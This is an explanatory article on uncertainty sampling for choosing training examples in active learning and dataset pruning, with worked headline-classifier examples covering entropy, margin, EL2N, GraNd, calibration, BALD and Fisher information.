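# Uncertainty sampling: choosing training examples by how unsure the model is

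## Choosing which examples to label or train on

Uncertainty sampling is a method for choosing a machine-learning model's training data. The current model makes predictions for a large collection of candidate examples, and the method selects those with the least certain predictions. A person then labels the selected examples or, if they already have labels, the model trains only on them. The name comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), which aimed to reduce the labeling needed to train programs that sort news stories by subject.

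The reason to choose which examples to label is that labeling costs money. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2021 commercial price of $6.40 for accurately marking out the contents of one image. At that rate, labeling 100,000 images would cost $640,000, and many of them may teach the model nothing it could not have learned from the others.

### A classifier and its decision boundary

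A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take one that reads newspaper headlines containing the word "bond" and sorts them into two classes, "financial" and "other" (bail, James Bond and so on). To keep the arithmetic small, suppose it looks only at *m*, the number of words in the headline to do with money, and *c*, the number to do with courts. From these it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit:

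- logit for "financial" = 1.5*m*
- logit for "other" = *c* + 1

The constants in these formulas are the model's parameters, and their values come from training. To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If *d* = 1.5*m* − *c* − 1 is the "financial" logit minus the other, the probability of "financial" is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

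| Headline | *m* | *c* | *d* | Probability of "financial" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank holds savings bond rate | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Judge denies bond to suspect | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 |

The classifier predicts whichever class has the higher probability, so its prediction changes where *d* = 0. On a chart of *m* against *c*, the points where *d* = 0 form a straight line called the decision boundary, and the headline about the trader lies exactly on it. A neural network computes its logits through many layers and its boundary can bend, but it converts logits to probabilities in the same way. "Uncertain" here describes only the computed probabilities, and a classifier can be wrong even when it gives its prediction a probability of 0.97.

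Training requires a measure of how wrong the model's probabilities are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If the first headline is labeled "financial", its loss is 0.03. The trader headline has a loss of 0.69 whichever label it has. If the bail headline were mislabeled "financial", its loss would be 3.05. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss over the training set. Yang and Loog (2018), in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, write the two-class loss as log(1 + e^(−*y* **w**·**x**)), where **x** holds the input's features, **w** holds the parameters, and *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the label. This is the same loss in different notation, to which they add a penalty on large parameters.

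A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. If the weight on money words grows from 1.5 to 1.8 by the next checkpoint, the trader headline's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Any score computed from the model's probabilities therefore applies only to the checkpoint that produced them.

### Missing labels and costly computation

People use uncertainty to select data in two different situations. In active learning, the labels are missing. An archive may hold 300,000 headlines with no record of their topics, and people have limited time to read and label them. Researchers call the source of labels the oracle or the teacher. It is usually a human expert, but it can also be a compute-intensive calculation. In *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), a study of fruit-harvesting robots, a deterministic feasibility check labels a fruit by whether the robot can reach it.

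In the other situation, every example already has a label and the aim is to save computation. Dataset pruning discards part of the data before training starts, while other methods repeatedly choose which examples to use during training. The selection score can use the labels, which changes which examples rank highest. For example, the misfiled bail headline has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so active learning, which uses only the probabilities, would pass it over as easy. Its cross-entropy, which also takes the label into account, is 3.05, making it the hardest of the three examples.

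Choosing examples to label and choosing labeled examples to train on were already distinct in 1994, when Lewis and Catlett's *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* compared uncertainty sampling with an older technique called windowing. Both techniques train a series of classifiers and add examples at each round, but windowing adds the examples that the current classifier gets wrong, so it needs all the labels in advance.

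Researchers dispute how much pruning saves. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) cites GraNd, a 2021 method that scores an example by the size of the parameter change it would cause. GraNd removed up to 25% of the image collection CIFAR-100 and 50% of the simpler CIFAR-10 with negligible loss of performance. Those percentages don't account for the computation needed to score the examples. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, counted selection and training time together and gave each method its best tested combination of subset size and training length. Some form of random subset or plain training on all the data performed best at all sixteen time budgets, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on the larger Tiny ImageNet.

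A selector has to process the whole dataset before it can discard anything, and keeping fewer examples does not shorten that scan. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million images, selecting a 5% subset took between 62% and 77% of the total time for the methods that Liu and Han timed. Their eleven selectors include several close relatives of label-free uncertainty sampling, but not the method itself, and they did not consider active learning. The scan is easier to justify in active learning because an hour of computing may cost less than a handful of expert labels.

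### The selection loop

Most work on active learning assumes a pool, a fixed collection of unlabelled examples available from the outset (*One Loop, Two Gains*, 2026). The alternative is a stream, in which examples arrive over time.

1. Label a small starting set, usually drawn at random.
2. Train the model on the labelled examples.
3. Run the model on every example in the pool and compute an uncertainty score for each.
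4. Select the *b* examples with the highest uncertainty.
5. Obtain their labels from the oracle.
6. Move them from the pool to the labelled set, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the label budget runs out or another stopping rule applies. If the three headlines above were the whole pool and *b* were 1, the first round would send the trader headline to the oracle.

The starting set can be tiny. Yang and Loog began with two labelled examples, one from each class. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) calls the starting set a warm-up set and assumes that it comes from the same distribution as the final test data. The examples added later do not come from that distribution, because step 4 deliberately picks unusual ones, so after a few rounds the labelled set is no longer representative of the pool.

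Lewis and Gale regarded a batch size *b* of 1 as ideal, because every new label can change the scores of all the remaining examples. But each round requires training the model and scoring the pool again, so larger batches save computation. In the experiments that Gonsior and colleagues surveyed, batch sizes ranged from 1 to 10,000.

### Random selection and the learning curve

Random selection is the baseline to beat. It gives every example in the pool the same chance of being labeled. It needs no scores, and its sample resembles the pool.

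To compare uncertainty sampling with random sampling, researchers plot a learning curve for each, ideally starting both from the same labelled set. The horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples, and the vertical axis is accuracy on a separate test set. The vertical distance between the curves is the accuracy gained by selecting examples at a given number of labels, and the horizontal distance is the number of labels saved at a given accuracy. The test set has to be a random sample, because accuracy on deliberately awkward examples is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones. Published experiments need no new labels for this, since the researchers start with labelled data, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the method selects that example. Someone using the method on unlabelled data has to pay for test labels as well as training labels.

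The curves of two methods often cross. One may climb quickly and flatten out while the other starts slowly and finishes higher, so which is better depends on how many examples can be labeled. A common summary is the average height of the curve, or the area under it. Yang and Loog used this measure in 2018 to compare nine selection methods with random selection on 44 datasets, all with a logistic classifier like the one above. Uncertainty sampling had the best record of the nine, beating random selection on 33 datasets, tying on 7 and losing on 4. Its average gain was small, with an area of 0.810 against 0.796 for random selection, where 1 is perfect.

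Later comparisons disagree. Among the earlier surveys that Gonsior and colleagues reviewed, three ranked uncertainty-based methods first, though each recommended a different variant, and others concluded that no method consistently beats random selection. A 2023 repeat of one large benchmark found no significant advantage over random selection for more than half of the methods it examined. Gonsior and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in set-up, such as the datasets, batch sizes, type of model and even software library, so a learning curve from one set-up is weak evidence for or against a method. They ran about 4.6 million combinations to measure the effect of these differences.

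### The 1994 experiment

Lewis and Gale were working with rare categories, for which random selection is close to hopeless. If 1 text in 1,000 belongs to a category and the budget allows 500 labels, a random sample contains no members about 60% of the time, and a classifier cannot learn a category from non-members alone. An established alternative, which they called relevance sampling, was to label the texts that the current classifier rates most likely to be members. This finds members, but it tends to find the same sort repeatedly, and it works worse as the classifier improves.

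Their data were 371,454 Associated Press newswire headlines from 1988 to early 1993, with 319,463 used for training and 51,991 for testing. They defined ten categories by matching strings in the keywords that the agency attached to each story. This made the labels messy. For example, the "bonds" category included stories about the civil-rights leader Julian Bond and an ornithologist named James Bond. The classifier added up the evidence from each word in a headline and passed the sum through a logistic function to estimate the probability that the headline belonged to a category.

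Each run started with three randomly chosen headlines from the category. Each of the next 249 rounds selected four headlines to label, the two with probabilities closest to 0.5 from above and the two closest from below, for a total of 999 labelled headlines. The table gives the average F-score over ten runs for the two selective methods and twenty runs for the full set. The F-score has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of headlines assigned to the category that belong there) with recall (the share of the category's headlines that the classifier finds).

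| Category | Members in training set | 999 by uncertainty | 999 by relevance | All 319,463 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tickertalk | 208 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| boxoffice | 314 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.647 |
| bonds | 470 | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.509 |
| nielsens | 511 | 0.801 | 0.567 | 0.741 |
| burma | 510 | 0.653 | 0.201 | 0.464 |
| dukakis | 642 | 0.136 | 0.035 | 0.163 |
| ireland | 780 | 0.416 | 0.170 | 0.288 |
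| quayle | 786 | 0.386 | 0.140 | 0.493 |
| budget | 1,176 | 0.290 | 0.141 | 0.235 |
| hostages | 1,560 | 0.477 | 0.177 | 0.498 |

In six of the ten categories, training on 999 selected headlines produced a better classifier than training on the entire set. Random samples of 1,000 did very badly in most categories. Random selection usually needed at least 100,000 headlines to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many. These figures are from the 1994 paper; the bibliography dblp lists a corrigendum with additional data that Lewis published in autumn 1995.

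Lewis and Gale took the selected sample's win over the full set as a sign that their training method made poor use of large samples. They thought the most likely cause was feature selection, which gave the full-set classifier several thousand word features, probably too many. (A subset can also beat the full data because of what the selection optimises, as discussed later.) The comparison with random samples does not depend on this problem, and Lewis and Catlett repeated it with a different kind of final classifier. They used the probabilistic model, which takes little compute, to choose headlines, then used those headlines to train a program that learns if-then rules. In nine categories, rules learned from 999 selected headlines had error rates close to or lower than those of rules learned from 10,000 random ones. This held only after they set the rule learner to weight false alarms at least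 three times as heavily as misses, to offset the surplus of rare-category headlines in the selected sample.

The starting set also matters most for rare categories. Lewis and Gale warned that without a usable initial classifier, the loop begins as a long, nearly random search. When the three starting headlines were badly unrepresentative of their category, the loop took many rounds to find more members. Even initial classifiers of equal quality could lead the search to different parts of the data. For several categories, the standard deviation between runs was 10% or more of the average score.

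Yang and Loog later reproduced this danger on an artificial dataset with two large clusters of points in the middle and smaller ones towards the corners. If both starting examples fall in the middle clusters, the first decision boundary is badly wrong. Uncertainty sampling then keeps selecting points close to that boundary and rarely selects points in the corners, whose labels would correct it. Random selection did far better on this dataset.

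## Turning a model's prediction into an uncertainty score

Lewis and Gale selected the headlines whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. This works for two classes, but with three or more there is no single probability to compare with 0.5, so uncertainty sampling needs a formula that turns the list of class probabilities into one number.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists three popular formulas. Here, *p*₁ is the highest class probability, *p*₂ is the second highest, and so on.

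- Least confidence is 1 − *p*₁. The selector takes the examples with the highest values.
- The margin is *p*₁ − *p*₂. A small margin means high uncertainty, so the selector takes the lowest values.
- Entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, summed over all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. The selector takes the highest values.

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank the examples in the same order, by how close *p*₁ is to 0.5. The second probability is 1 − *p*₁, so the margin is 2*p*₁ − 1 and the entropy also depends only on *p*₁. As *p*₁ rises from 0.5 to 1, least confidence and entropy fall and the margin widens.

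That shared order may not be the best one. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) proves that no score based only on the predicted probability can, in general, rank examples by how much their labels would improve classification, even for a two-class logistic model with a straight boundary. For example, the headline classifier gives a probability of 0.50 to a headline with two money words and two court words, and also to one with four money words and five court words. Every formula above gives the two headlines the same score, although labeling one may improve the classifier more than labeling the other.

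With three classes the formulas can disagree completely. Suppose the headline classifier now splits "other" into "courts" and "the rest", and gives these probabilities:

| Headline | Financial | Courts | The rest | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| Bond decision delayed | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.01 |
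| Bond makes a comeback | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.05** |

Each formula would send a different headline (in bold) to the oracle. Margin picks the first because two classes are almost equally likely, and the third class has no effect on the score. Entropy picks the last because all three classes are plausible. A heat map in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern for three labels in general. Margin tends to pick examples where the model confuses two classes, and entropy tends to pick those where it confuses all three.

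When there are many classes, entropy can rate a confident prediction as more uncertain than an even split between two classes. If a model with 1,000 classes gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999, the entropy is 1.02. If it gives two classes 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69. Entropy would therefore select the first example, while least confidence and margin would both select the second.

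How much the choice of formula matters in practice varies. In *Active Learning for the Optimal Design of Multinomial Classification in Physics*, Ding, Martín-Guerrero and colleagues (2021) simulated 441 three-level quantum systems on a grid, where the class was the level with the largest share. They gave a logistic classifier one labelled example of each class and used each formula to choose the rest. Least confidence mostly chose points in the middle of the grid, while margin and entropy more often chose points near the border between two classes. The classifier still reached nearly 90% accuracy with under 5% of the points labelled, and all three formulas gave similar results. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* compared least confidence with margin on four ten-class image datasets. Averaged over ten runs, their final accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

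### Cross-entropy and entropy

None of these formulas needs a label. If the label is available, the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the recorded label's probability, can serve as a score too. (Perplexity, a common measure for language models, is *e* raised to the average of this score.)

Entropy and cross-entropy are closely related. Suppose the label is unknown, and imagine drawing it at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. Class *k* comes up with probability *p*ₖ, and the cross-entropy is then −ln *p*ₖ. The average over all possible draws is

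Σ *p*ₖ × (−ln *p*ₖ) = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

which is the entropy. Entropy is therefore the cross-entropy to expect if the model's probabilities are correct. Least confidence has a similar meaning: it is the chance that the predicted class is wrong, again if the probabilities are correct.

If the model's probabilities are incorrect, entropy can be a poor guide to the loss. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to the two classes for every example in a group, but half the examples belong to each class, the entropy of each prediction is 0.20 and the average cross-entropy is 1.52.

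For a single example with two classes, the scores compare as follows:

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The entropy in the last two rows is the average of their cross-entropies, weighted by the model's probabilities: 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.20. On the boundary the two scores are equal because either label would give the same loss. (The misfiled bail headline had a cross-entropy of 3.05 because its unrounded probability was 0.047.)

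Cross-entropy ranks the confidently wrong example first, the boundary example second and the confidently right one last. Entropy ranks the boundary example first and ties the other two. In dataset pruning, cross-entropy therefore keeps the examples the model gets most wrong, some of which will be mislabeled.

### EL2N and the gradient norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two other scores that use the label. The simpler one is EL2N. It treats the recorded label as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class (a "one-hot" label), subtracts this from the list of predicted probabilities, and takes the length of the difference:

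EL2N = ‖**p** − **y**‖ = √Σ(*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)².

With two classes, EL2N is √2 times the probability of the wrong class, so the three rows of the table above would score 0.71, 1.34 and 0.07. Cross-entropy ranks them in the same order, but it grows without limit as the probability of the recorded label approaches zero, while EL2N cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

With more than two classes, EL2N and cross-entropy can rank examples differently, because EL2N also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes. Suppose the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.4, so the cross-entropy is 0.92. EL2N is 0.85 if one wrong class has the other 0.6, and 0.73 if two wrong classes have 0.3 each.

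EL2N comes from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the logits *z*, the loss is −*z*ᵧ + ln Σ e^(*z*ₖ), where *y* is the recorded class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class *k* is *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ. The vector **p** − **y** is therefore the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. EL2N is the length of this vector, so it measures how strongly the example pushes on the logits during training.

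Training changes the logits indirectly, by updating the parameters. The other score, GraNd, is the length of the gradient of an example's loss with respect to all the parameters. Paul and colleagues define both scores as averages over training runs and used ten runs in their experiments.

The argument for GraNd rests on a proof about leaving one example out of a training step. Leaving it out changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence on that step. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large influence, because large gradients from different examples can cancel out.

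By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is the sum over classes of *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ times the gradient of that class's logit. If the logit gradients are roughly at right angles and similar in size across classes and examples, GraNd is roughly proportional to EL2N. In the experiments, this approximation became accurate after a few epochs (passes through the training data).

EL2N leaves out the length of the input. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, finds that for a linear classifier, the length of the gradient is EL2N multiplied by the length of the input **x**. The two headlines with probabilities of 0.50 have the same EL2N, but the one with four money words and five court words has the longer input and so the larger gradient.

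*PEAKS* (Gurbuz, Zheng and Dovrolis, 2025) also combines the prediction error with a property of the input. It approximates how one training step on a labelled example changes the logits of other examples in its class by multiplying the example's prediction error by the similarity between its features and theirs. The selection score uses this product, partly because error alone could favour mislabelled or atypical examples.

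#### The correction to GraNd

The original 2021 paper reported that GraNd scores computed at initialisation, before any training, selected subsets that gave much better test accuracy than random subsets. Kirsch could not reproduce this on CIFAR-10, either with an updated version of the original code or with a new implementation. GraNd at initialisation did no better than random pruning and mostly reflected the length of the input, as the linear case would suggest.

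Paul and colleagues could still reproduce their published results with the old software, and Kirsch traced the discrepancy to a bug in a library called Flax. When the program tried to load the checkpoint from step 0, Flax treated the step as unspecified and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores "at initialisation" had come from trained networks.

Paul and colleagues have since published a corrected version that withdraws the claim about pruning at initialisation. The other results still hold. Kirsch reproduced the pruning results for EL2N at epoch 20 and found that GraNd performed similarly at that epoch. The pruning levels mentioned earlier do not depend on scores from untrained networks.

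### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

All these scores use the model's probabilities without checking whether they are accurate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model makes predictions with a probability of 0.8, 80% of them are correct. If only 60% were correct, the model would be overconfident.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The predicted class stays the same. Practitioners usually fit *T* on labelled data kept out of training.

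With two classes, temperature scaling does not change which examples uncertainty sampling selects. The higher probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)), where *g* is the gap between the two logits, so a larger gap means a higher probability at any temperature. In the original headline classifier, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for the savings-bond headline from 0.97 to 0.85 and for the bail headline from 0.95 to 0.82. The trader headline stays at 0.50, and the order is unchanged.

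With three or more classes, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give this example:

| Logits | Highest probability at *T* = 1 | Highest probability at *T* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Least confidence would select the second example at *T* = 1 and the first at *T* = 3. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top class and its nearest rival, which is only 0.1 for the second example. At high temperatures, all the gaps matter, and the second example is the more confident prediction because its third class is far behind. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank differently by confidence at each of three temperatures.

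Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two examples change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since the order can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the crossing point, as it does in their example. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed how well confidence separated their correct predictions from their wrong ones. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved this separation more. These experiments tested when a classifier should decline to answer, not which examples to label, but both tasks depend on how the examples are ranked.

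Calibration errors can do more damage when they vary from one example to another, because they can change how examples rank by uncertainty even with only two classes. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by multiplying each image's logits by its own random factor. Least confidence then selected less useful images, and accuracy fell.

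Correcting the probabilities during active learning by fitting a temperature requires labelled examples that could otherwise be used for training. In the same study, setting aside 20% of the labelled examples for this significantly lowered accuracy. The labelled set also differs from the pool, so a temperature fitted to the labelled set may not suit the pool. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling and similar corrections work much less well on data that differ strongly from the data used to fit them.

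How the model is trained between rounds also affects calibration. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) compared retraining from the original pretrained weights in every round with continuing from the previous checkpoint. They used entropy to select texts from six datasets. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the average cross-entropy on test data was 0.53 with retraining from the original weights and 0.78 with continued training. The two approaches classified about equally well, so a learning curve of accuracy would not show this difference. Omar and colleagues leave open whether better calibration leads to better selections.

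It is also unclear how serious the problem is for current models. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that modern networks are often better calibrated than older ones before any correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* instead found larger calibration errors in current image models, though temperature scaling brought them level with older models.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

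Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.5 can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a coin toss and a Finnish word that means either "heads" or "tails". No amount of study would help someone predict the toss, so its uncertainty is irreducible ("aleatoric"). Learning Finnish would settle the meaning of the word, so its uncertainty is reducible ("epistemic"). A label is more useful where the uncertainty is reducible, but entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

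Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed "epistemic uncertainty sampling", which selects the examples with the most reducible uncertainty. Their method, for two classes, considers every model that the classifier could have learned and asks how strongly each class could be supported:

1. For each possible model, compute how well it fits the labelled data compared with the best-fitting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
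2. Compute how far the model favours the class, as the probability of that class minus the probability of the other.
3. Take the smaller of these two numbers. The support for the class is the largest value that any model achieves.

The reducible uncertainty is the support for the less supported class. It is high when models that fit the data well strongly favour opposite classes. The irreducible uncertainty is 1 minus the support for the more supported class.

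A classifier that looks only at an example's labelled neighbours makes this easy to calculate. Suppose *n* neighbours belong to each class. A model that favours one class by *s* then has a relative fit of (1 − *s*²)ⁿ. The fit falls as *s* rises, so the support is the value at which the two are equal, (1 − *s*²)ⁿ = *s*. Both classes have the same support, which gives:

| Neighbours in each class | Entropy | Reducible | Irreducible |
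| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

An even split between classes could easily be chance among two neighbours, but among 200 it is strong evidence that the classes are mixed in that region, and another label would change little. Entropy is the same in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues reported promising results, but for some classifiers their score requires solving a difficult optimisation problem for every example. Hoarau and colleagues developed a version that handles more than two classes and uses only the model's output. They also note that researchers have recently questioned whether total uncertainty is simply the sum of its two parts.

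For neural networks, a common alternative is BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which compares the predictions of several plausible models. It gets these models from one network using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time the network processes the example. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference, called the mutual information between the label and the parameters, estimates how much the label would reveal about the parameters.

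Suppose every pass through the network gives a probability of 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each individual prediction, so BALD is 0. If instead half the passes give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. But each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.20, so BALD is 0.49. The predictions are confident but contradict each other, which suggests that a label could show which are right.

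BALD can only detect disagreement that dropout produces. If every pass gives the same confident but wrong prediction, the score is close to zero. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that BALD, like least confidence, relies on predicted probabilities that a biased starting set may distort.

In the experiments of *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, BALD had no consistent advantage over least confidence. The table gives the average final accuracy over ten runs:

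| Dataset | Random | Least confidence | BALD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.6% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.9% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 63.8% | 66.1% | 65.9% |

One possible reason is that most images in these datasets have a clear correct label. BALD's advantage should be greatest where many examples are truly ambiguous, because entropy and least confidence waste labels on those examples.

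## Why examples near the decision boundary are informative

Least confidence, margin and entropy all tend to select examples near the decision boundary. The benefit is easiest to see with a classifier that learns only one number.

### Bisection on a line

Suppose each headline has a score from 0 to 1,000 for how financial its vocabulary is. Headlines that score 371 or above are "financial", and the rest are "other". The classifier has to learn this threshold from labels.

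Bisection starts by labeling a headline at 500, the middle of the range. Its label is "financial", so the threshold is no higher than 500. A headline at 250 is "other", one at 375 is "financial" and one at 312.5 is "other". After these four labels, the threshold must lie between 312.5 and 375, which is a sixteenth of the range. Each further label halves the interval, so after ten labels it is 1/1,024 of the range, just under one point.

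This is uncertainty sampling with a classifier that places its boundary midway between the highest example known to be "other" and the lowest known to be "financial". The classifier is least certain about the example at the midpoint, and either label for that example rules out half of the remaining thresholds.

Labeling a random example helps only if the example falls inside the interval that could still contain the threshold. Once that interval is a hundredth of the range, earlier labels already imply the answer for 99 random examples out of 100. With *n* random labels, the gap around the threshold averages about 2/*n* of the range, so narrowing it to one part in 1,000 takes about 2,000 labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general rule that reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε random labels, or log₂(1/ε) labels chosen by bisection. For an error rate of one in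 a million, that is about a million random labels or about 20 chosen by bisection.

The reduction in labels applies to any training method. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels can match the error rate that a given method reaches with *m* random ones. For 1,000 examples, that is about 11 labels. Bisection finds where the labels change, which determines the labels of all the other examples.

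All this assumes that the labels contain no errors, that there is only one boundary, and that the pool contains examples close to each midpoint.

A single wrong label can ruin the search. If the oracle labels the headline at 500 "other", bisection discards everything below 500 and never returns to it. Every later answer is "financial", so the search ends just above 500, and the classifier misclassifies everything from 371 to 500, or 13% of the range. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (*Agnostic Active Learning*, 2006) point out that the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to noise, so the method requests labels where they are least reliable.

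If errors were equally likely everywhere and independent of one another, a modest number of extra questions would compensate for them. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that finding a position among *n* takes at least about log₂(*n*)/*I* questions on average, where *I* is the information in one noisy answer, in bits. When 10% of answers are wrong, *I* is 0.53, so finding a position among 1,000 takes about 19 questions, plus a few more for high confidence.

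Error rates near a boundary are rarely uniform. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies a search in which the chance of each answer changes gradually with position, as it does in a logistic classifier. Near the threshold, correcting for errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer is slow, because it takes hundreds of answers at every step to reliably tell a 60:40 split from an even one.

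Balcan and colleagues propose a more cautious algorithm, A². It keeps every threshold that could still be the best, given statistical bounds on each one's error, and labels random examples from the region where these thresholds disagree. A² needs only about log(1/ε) labels for this problem if the noise rate is small compared with ε.

The assumption of a single boundary matters just as much. Suppose the "financial" headlines occupy one short stretch of the line, with "other" on both sides. If the stretch holds one headline in 1,000, almost every label is "other" and rules out only the few stretches that would have contained that headline. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, proves that no method of choosing which headlines to label helps much here, and that the same is true of a straight boundary that cuts a small slice off a circle of points. If the stretch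 holds a fifth of the headlines, it takes about five random labels to find a financial one, and bisection can then locate each end with ten or so more. Rare categories are hard to start on because random labels seldom find a member.

### Fisher information in logistic regression

Logistic regression allows for noise by treating each label as a random draw. The probability of "financial" is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = **w**·**x**. In the original headline classifier, **x** is (*m*, *c*, 1) and **w** is (1.5, −1, −1). Training estimates **w** from the labels, and a label is informative if it makes that estimate more precise.

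Fisher information is the standard measure of how informative an example is. For one label, it is the expected curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the parameters. When the loss curves sharply, even slightly wrong parameters fit noticeably worse.

1. Write *y* = 1 for "financial" and *y* = 0 for "other". The loss is −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).
2. Its derivative with respect to *d* is *p* − *y*. Since *d* = **w**·**x**, the gradient with respect to **w** is (*p* − *y*)**x**.
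3. Differentiate again. The label *y* is a constant, and the derivative of *p* with respect to *d* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the second derivative is the matrix *p*(1 − *p*)**xx**ᵀ.

An example's information matrix does not depend on its label, so a selector can compute it before anyone labels the example. Inverting the sum of these matrices over the labelled set gives the approximate variance of the estimated parameters.

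The factor *p*(1 − *p*) equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)², so it peaks at *p* = 0.5, on the decision boundary. It is 0.25 there and 0.0475 at *p* = 0.95, so for the same input **x**, one label at the boundary is about as informative as five at 0.95. The peak is broad, and at *p* = 0.7 the factor is still 84% of its maximum.

Labels near the boundary carry the most information even though they are the most random. The noise in a label has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at the boundary, but the probability also responds fastest to the parameters there. Raising *d* by 0.1 changes *p* by 0.025 at the boundary and by only 0.005 where *p* is 0.95. The information is the square of this rate of response, *p*²(1 − *p*)², divided by the variance of the noise, which leaves *p*(1 − *p*). Similarly, tossing a fair coin gives more information about its log-odds than tossing a heavily biased one, as Fithian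 and Hastie (2013) note in *Local case-control sampling*.

The other factor, **xx**ᵀ, depends on the input. Longer input vectors give more information about the parameters. The two headlines with a probability of 0.50 in the previous section have **x** = (2, 2, 1) and **x** = (4, 5, 1), with squared lengths of 9 and 42. The diagonals of their information matrices sum to 2.25 and 10.5.

The example with the larger total is not always the better choice, because its value also depends on which parameters the existing labels have already determined. Some selection methods therefore use the whole matrix. Yang and Loog describe one that picks the example whose information best matches what is needed to classify the pool as a whole. In their benchmark, such methods performed worse overall than plain uncertainty sampling.

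A label on the decision boundary carries no information about the overall size of **w**, because **w**·**x** = 0 there. Doubling every parameter keeps the boundary in place but makes every prediction away from it more confident. A classifier trained mostly on boundary examples can therefore predict the right classes but estimate their probabilities badly.

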